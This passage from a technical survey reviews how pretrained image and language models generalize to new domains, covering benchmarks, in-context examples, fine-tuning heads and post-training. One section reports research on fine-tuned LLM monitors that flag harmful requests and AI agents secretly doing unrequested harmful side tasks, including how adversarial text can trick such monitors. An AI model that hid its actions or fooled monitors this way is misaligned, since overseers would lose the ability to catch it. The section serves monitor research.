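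### When staying close helps

These cases suggest that staying close to the pretrained model helps when its features already separate the classes in the target domain, and hurts when they mainly encode an irrelevant difference. CLIP's features separate objects in sketches and paintings, so most limits on fine-tuning help there. Phikon-v2's features grouped tissue by hospital, and changing them helped. MIRO is an intermediate case, since the best strength of its penalty depended on the pretrained model.

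The rule concerns the quality of the features, and a model with low zero-shot accuracy can still have good ones. On iWildCam, CLIP's features may separate animal species that the captions do not name, which would explain why interpolating toward the zero-shot model helped in Wortsman's experiments.

Shen's experiments with contrastive pretraining showed that a difference between domains is not always harmful. It becomes a problem when it changes where the class boundary should lie.

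A team with several source domains can check this before choosing a method by training a linear head on frozen features from all but one of them and testing it on the held-out domain. If the head does well on the held-out domain, there is good reason to stay close to the pretrained model. If it does well only on the domains it was trained on, the features probably need to change, and fine-tuning should target the difference between domains. The check can still miss a difference that appears only in the target domain, such as a scanner that none of the source hospitals use.

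## Language models across text domains and tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns images, where a new domain usually means that the pictures look different. Text can change in more ways. A model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews may be applied to restaurant reviews (a new topic), tweets (a new source), reviews by someone with unusual tastes (a new author) or text with slang newer than its training data (a new period). The task can also change, because a language model takes its instructions as part of the input. Someone who fine-tunes a model to detect spam can then ask it to detect fraud.

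Developers can turn a pretrained language model into a classifier in several ways:

- In prompting, the weights stay fixed. The user writes an instruction and often adds a few solved cases, known as in-context examples. These are then the only labeled source data.
- In fine-tuning with a new head, developers attach a linear layer with random weights and train it together with the backbone, as with images.
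- In pattern-based fine-tuning, developers rewrite each input as a question with a one-word answer and train the model to produce that word. The model's own output layer, which scores every word in its vocabulary, serves as the head.

### Early benchmarks

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 models on seven datasets split by topic, genre or source. The older models counted words or used ready-made word vectors. On judging how similar two sentences are, the score of an LSTM (an older network that reads words in order) fell by more than 35% on text from a new source, while that of the transformer RoBERTa rose slightly. BERT, fine-tuned on transcribed telephone calls, scored 81.4% on other calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

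The amount of pretraining text does not fully explain the difference, since the GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. In one exception, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained transformers less robust than the older models (*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*).

BERT's nearly constant accuracy suggests that some of these shifts were mild. Two later benchmarks used larger shifts. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds 15 test sets from other sources to eight tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. All 19 fine-tuned models did worse on the new sets, losing 20% of their in-domain score on average. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

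Yang and colleagues also gave people instructions and a few in-domain examples, then asked them to label the new test sets. People's average score fell from 87.1 to 80.1, so the models probably lost some points because the new test sets are harder. But every model lost at least 14.5 points, about twice the human loss.

The largest drop was on judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, where ELECTRA-large fell from 74.3 to 37.9. The new test set came from school exams and labels "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." as unacceptable. Both halves are fairly ordinary English, but the answer contradicts itself. The new test set therefore changed what the label means as well as where the text comes from, and a better backbone can't fix a change in the label's meaning.

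Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that many earlier tests were too easy. A common choice was to train on one set of film reviews and test on another. They fine-tuned T5-large on Amazon product reviews, where it reached 90.9%. It scored 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb and 89.3% on Yelp, but 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a set of sentences written to mislead classifiers. (IMDb has only two classes and Amazon three, which makes IMDb easier.)

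The BOSS benchmark covers five tasks, each with one source dataset and three test sets from other sources. For each kind of source, the selection process favored the dataset on which the fine-tuned model's performance dropped the most. Five methods designed for robustness did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning, similar to the results in DomainBed.

On most BOSS test sets, OOD scores rose linearly with ID scores. In question answering, however, OOD scores rose slowly at first and faster once ID scores were high. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose as ID accuracy improved. A plausible reason is that models learn shortcuts first, and ANLI's writers targeted those shortcuts.

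### Prompting or fine-tuning

Results for prompting differ between the two benchmarks. In BOSS, models fine-tuned on plenty of source data did much better in-domain, but large language models with in-context examples did better out-of-domain. In GLUE-X, GPT-3.5 with one in-context example per label averaged 78.4 in-domain and 66.9 out-of-domain. Its score fell less than ELECTRA-large's but was almost 8 points lower out-of-domain.

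Yuan and colleagues' choice of test sets probably explains part of the disagreement. They chose the sets on which a fine-tuned T5 does worst, which puts fine-tuned models at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-A disadvantages the ResNet-50. A prompted model with different weaknesses then looks more robust. GLUE-X's test sets were not selected this way.

The prompted models in both studies are also far weaker than those of late 2026. A rerun with newer models would probably favor prompting more, although their pretraining data may include more of the test sets.

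### In-context examples from another topic

A prompted model's accuracy can also depend on the domain of the examples in its prompt. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) tested this in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*. Their design was cleaner than that of the benchmarks because they kept the test texts fixed and changed only the examples. One task was to tell two genres apart, such as reviews and news. The other was to tell human writing from text that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote on the same topic in the same style.

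For each of 25 topics, they tested the model on ten texts about that topic, with in-context examples either about the same topic or from texts as far from it as possible. If the test topic is sport, the off-topic examples might be album reviews and election news. A model could infer from these that reviews are about music and news is about politics, and neither rule helps with sport.

The researchers then tried a more detailed prompt that listed features to use, such as tone, sentence structure and purpose, and ruled out topic and length. The table gives accuracy in percent.

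| Task and model | On-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic, detailed prompt | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre, GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 | 33% |
| Genre, Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 47% |
| Genre, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 73% |
| Genre, GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 23% |
| Generated text, GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 85.2 | all |
| Generated text, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 61% |
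| Generated text, Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 76.4 | 91% |

GPT-4o had the highest genre accuracy with on-topic examples but lost the most, almost 22 points, when the examples came from other topics. BERT, fine-tuned on the same few off-topic examples, scored 64.4% on genre and 62.0% on generated text, both below GPT-4o.

The last column may overstate how much of the gap the method closed, because Roussinov and colleagues report the detailed prompt only with off-topic examples. That prompt might have raised accuracy with on-topic examples too, as GPT-4o's 85.2% on generated text, higher than its score with on-topic examples, suggests. Each figure also comes from only about 250 test texts, so differences of two or three points mean little.

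The method also requires a person to name the features that carry over to the new domain, whereas CORAL and IRM look for them by comparing several source domains. Naming them is easy for genre but would be harder for a task where nobody knows in advance what will change.

### Whether one test set predicts another

Many studies of language models test generalization on a single new dataset. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that do well on one OOD test set are more likely to do well on another.

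They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is making music" and contradicts "The man is asleep". They removed the neutral pairs, leaving two possible answers and a chance level of 50%. They used LoRA to fine-tune OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion) on 32, 64 or 128 examples. The examples came from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, or from MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. They used seven other datasets as OOD tests.

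A plain correlation between two OOD scores would say little, because both scores rise as the model gets better at the source task. The team therefore removed the effect of ID accuracy. Let $s_t$ be the ID accuracy at checkpoint $t$ of the fine-tuning run and $s_t^{d}$ the accuracy on OOD test set $d$. They fitted a curve $f^{d}$ that predicts the second from the first and computed the residual

$$e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}(s_t).$$

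The residual resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of a collection of different models. If the curve predicts 60% on a test set and a checkpoint scores 64%, the residual is 4 points. The partial correlation of two test sets is the correlation of their residuals. It is positive if checkpoints that score higher than predicted on one set also tend to score higher than predicted on the other.

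The partial correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and on average they were similar after training on SNLI and on MNLI.

The table shows the practical problem more directly by comparing the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

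| Test set | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | general sentence pairs | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | pairs on which simple rules of thumb fail | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
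| PAWS | misleading paraphrases | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Testing only on SciTail would lead a team to conclude that OPT generalizes better by 16 points, while testing only on PAWS would lead it to conclude that OPT generalizes worse by 20. With images, the most robust source of web pretraining data likewise depended on which shifted version of ImageNet Nguyen's group used.

The correlations are weaker evidence, partly because they come from three short runs per setting. OLMo2's OOD accuracy changed fairly smoothly during training, so its residuals may be mostly noise, whereas OPT's accuracy swung widely. WNLI and PAWS are other tasks recast as inference, so low scores on them may reflect a change of task as much as a change of domain. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data, though their checks suggest that the models had not simply memorized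 them.

### Why the choice of head matters

Kumar's feature-distortion theory predicts that fine-tuning from a random head lowers OOD accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues point out that Mosbach's group (2023) and Haoran Yang's group (2024) nevertheless found that fine-tuned language models generalize well. Both groups used pattern-based fine-tuning, which does not start from a random head, so their results do not contradict the theory.

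In Boglioni's experiments, the pattern was the first sentence, then "Question:" and the second sentence, then "Yes or No?". The model already has output weights for "Yes" and "No", and pretraining has adjusted its features to work with them, whereas a model with a random head must first learn output weights that fit its features. Pattern-based fine-tuning therefore resembles building CLIP's starting head from captions, or probing before fine-tuning.

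However, reusing the output layer does not guarantee a good start. After fine-tuning on 32 SNLI examples, OLMo2 7B scored only 56.7% on SNLI, close to chance, and it needed 128 examples to reach 90.6%. In the theory's terms, the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal head was probably still large.

Boglioni's team trained small LoRA corrections on at most 128 examples, while Kumar's team updated every weight on much larger datasets. Either the use of LoRA or the small training set could have limited distortion. None of these studies fine-tuned the same language model on the same data with both kinds of head, which would be a cleaner test. On one GLUE-X task, probing before fine-tuning RoBERTa helped slightly, which fits the theory, but probing alone did badly both in-domain and out-of-domain.

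### Training classifiers that watch for harm

AI developers use language models to flag harmful behavior, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack or an AI agent hiding its actions from the people it works for. A prompted model needs no labeled data, but a fine-tuned classifier is often more robust. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) combined the two approaches. They fine-tuned models on classification tasks that each had their own written criteria, then tested them on new tasks with new criteria.

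The experiments used Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each training example was a prompt containing the criteria and a transcript, and the model had to answer with a single token, 1 or 0. The main test used transcripts of AI agents working on coding tasks. In some, the agent also did something harmful that nobody had requested. The training and test transcripts came from different simulated environments.

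Training a model only on requests for help with cyberattacks raised its AUC on agent transcripts by 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one. As a hypothetical example, if training on agent transcripts raised the untrained model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.92, training on cyberattack requests would raise it to 0.89.

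Other training tasks transferred less, and the most similar one, cyberattacks, transferred best. Adding cyberattack examples also helped when some agent transcripts were available, even with 14 times as many cyberattack examples as transcripts. Rewording the criteria or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 made no difference.

The fine-tuned models failed in two situations, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing" and "sticking". In overflowing, a model that had learned to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical weapons requests and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. To show sticking, they gave the trained model transcripts like those in its training data but asked "is the user French?" The model kept answering yes to the harmful ones, though it had answered this question correctly before training.

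Both failures probably have the same cause. When a model is trained on a single task, the criteria are the same in every example, so it can ignore them and infer the rule from the transcripts. The main experiment did not reveal this problem because the agent transcripts looked different enough from the cyberattack requests that the model used the new prompt. Language models can therefore fail on familiar data when the question changes, contrary to the usual expectation that accuracy is safest there.

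This is a practical risk for monitors because companies revise their rules about what to flag, then apply the new rules to the same stream of conversations that supplied the training data. A classifier that sticks would keep applying the old rules, and its score on the old test set would not reveal the problem. Overflowing causes false alarms, which matter because most conversations are harmless. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless conversations, reviewers have to deal with 10,000 mistakes. Martin and Roger therefore used a second score for strong classifiers, which counts only the results at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

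Their remedy is to add ordinary instruction-following data, in which the right response depends on the prompt. This largely corrected both failures and only slightly lowered accuracy on the training task. One mixture had 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, or about 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million others. When the two kinds were shuffled together, the classification tokens hardly affected the average loss and much of the benefit disappeared. Training on classification first and instructions afterward gave results comparable to classification training alone at all three model sizes. Giving the classification tokens 125 times the weight also worked on the smallest model.

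Resistance to adversarial text also transferred between domains. After the team trained the classifier on cyberattack requests containing text meant to trick it, the classifier also resisted similar text in an agent's messages. The size of this effect depended on the learning rate.

These results come almost entirely from one family of models, and an AI wrote the cyberattack conversations. The agents in the test transcripts were also acting out assigned side tasks, so the results don't show how well such a monitor would catch an agent that chose to hide something.

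### Side effects on other tasks

Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on cyberattack classification did not reduce its general abilities. Its score went from 85.4% to 85.6% on a test of following instructions, and from 59.5% to 59.6% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

A smaller model was more fragile. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to predict the share of Americans who chose each answer to opinion survey questions. On questions absent from training, fine-tuning reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers from 0.22 to 0.13.

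Jo then fine-tuned on one of eight survey topics at a time and tested on the others. Predictions improved for nearly every pair of topics, and some of the largest gains came from training on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the model's confidence rather than from learning about opinions. Dividing the original model's scores by one constant for all questions, which changes only its confidence, lowered the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A model could learn such an adjustment from any topic.

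After the survey training, the model answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. After training on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it answered more correctly, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. Jo can only guess why the two kinds of training had opposite effects.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

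In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce reference answers word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Because the model doesn't have to copy the wording or reasoning of the source examples, it might fit the source domain less closely.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of post-training in more than 100 models. Most combine a 1.7- or 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model with a frozen network that encodes DNA, gene activity or proteins. In the DNA task, the model explains how a genetic variant leads to a disease, and the out-of-domain (OOD) test uses molecular networks absent from training. In the gene activity task, it picks a drug target, and the OOD test uses a liver cancer absent from the training data.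 In the protein task, it predicts what a protein does, and the OOD test uses two new species.

With more supervised fine-tuning, ID accuracy kept rising for longer than OOD accuracy. On the DNA task, the smaller model's ID accuracy rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. Its OOD accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs, then fell back to 68% after 32. Andreassen's image models also lost effective robustness late in fine-tuning, but their OOD accuracy kept rising.

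Training on more examples was safer than repeating the same ones. In single-epoch training, increasing the protein examples from 4,000 to 20,000 doubled the smaller model's OOD score from 0.11 to 0.22 and raised the larger model's from 0.24 to 0.30. The gains flattened out, but the scores did not fall.

The team then trained the best supervised checkpoints further with reinforcement learning, which raised both ID and OOD scores. The OOD score rose by about 0.05 on the DNA task and about 0.08 on the protein task with the larger model. Most of the gain came in the first few epochs.

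The protein gain is the difference between the first reinforcement learning checkpoint and the best one, so it does not measure the improvement over the supervised model. On the gene activity task, the smallest model got worse when reinforcement learning began, which makes its gain from that low point look larger. The protein results also come from a single run per setting.

A better comparison divides a fixed number of epochs between the two methods. With eight epochs on the DNA task, one to three supervised epochs followed by reinforcement learning gave the best OOD accuracy, about 78%. Eight supervised epochs gave about 71% with the smaller Qwen3 model and 68% with a Gemma model. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixture. The comparison somewhat favors reinforcement learning, because the model has to write several answers to each question, so each epoch takes more computation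 than a supervised one.

Martin and Roger likewise got their strongest classifier from supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. They tested models that reason in writing before judging a transcript. Supervised training on the single-token answers, without written reasoning, did about as well as reinforcement learning on the full task, although they had not tuned the reinforcement learning carefully.

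Some of reinforcement learning's advantage in OOD scores may come from staying close to the starting model. Fesser's version penalizes the model when its outputs drift from the starting model's, much like the limits on fine-tuning that protect CLIP. The best settings also used smaller LoRA corrections for reinforcement learning (rank 16) than for supervised training (rank 64 to 256), which restricts how the weights can change. Fesser and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning with the same penalty, so it is unclear whether the reward itself produces the better scores.
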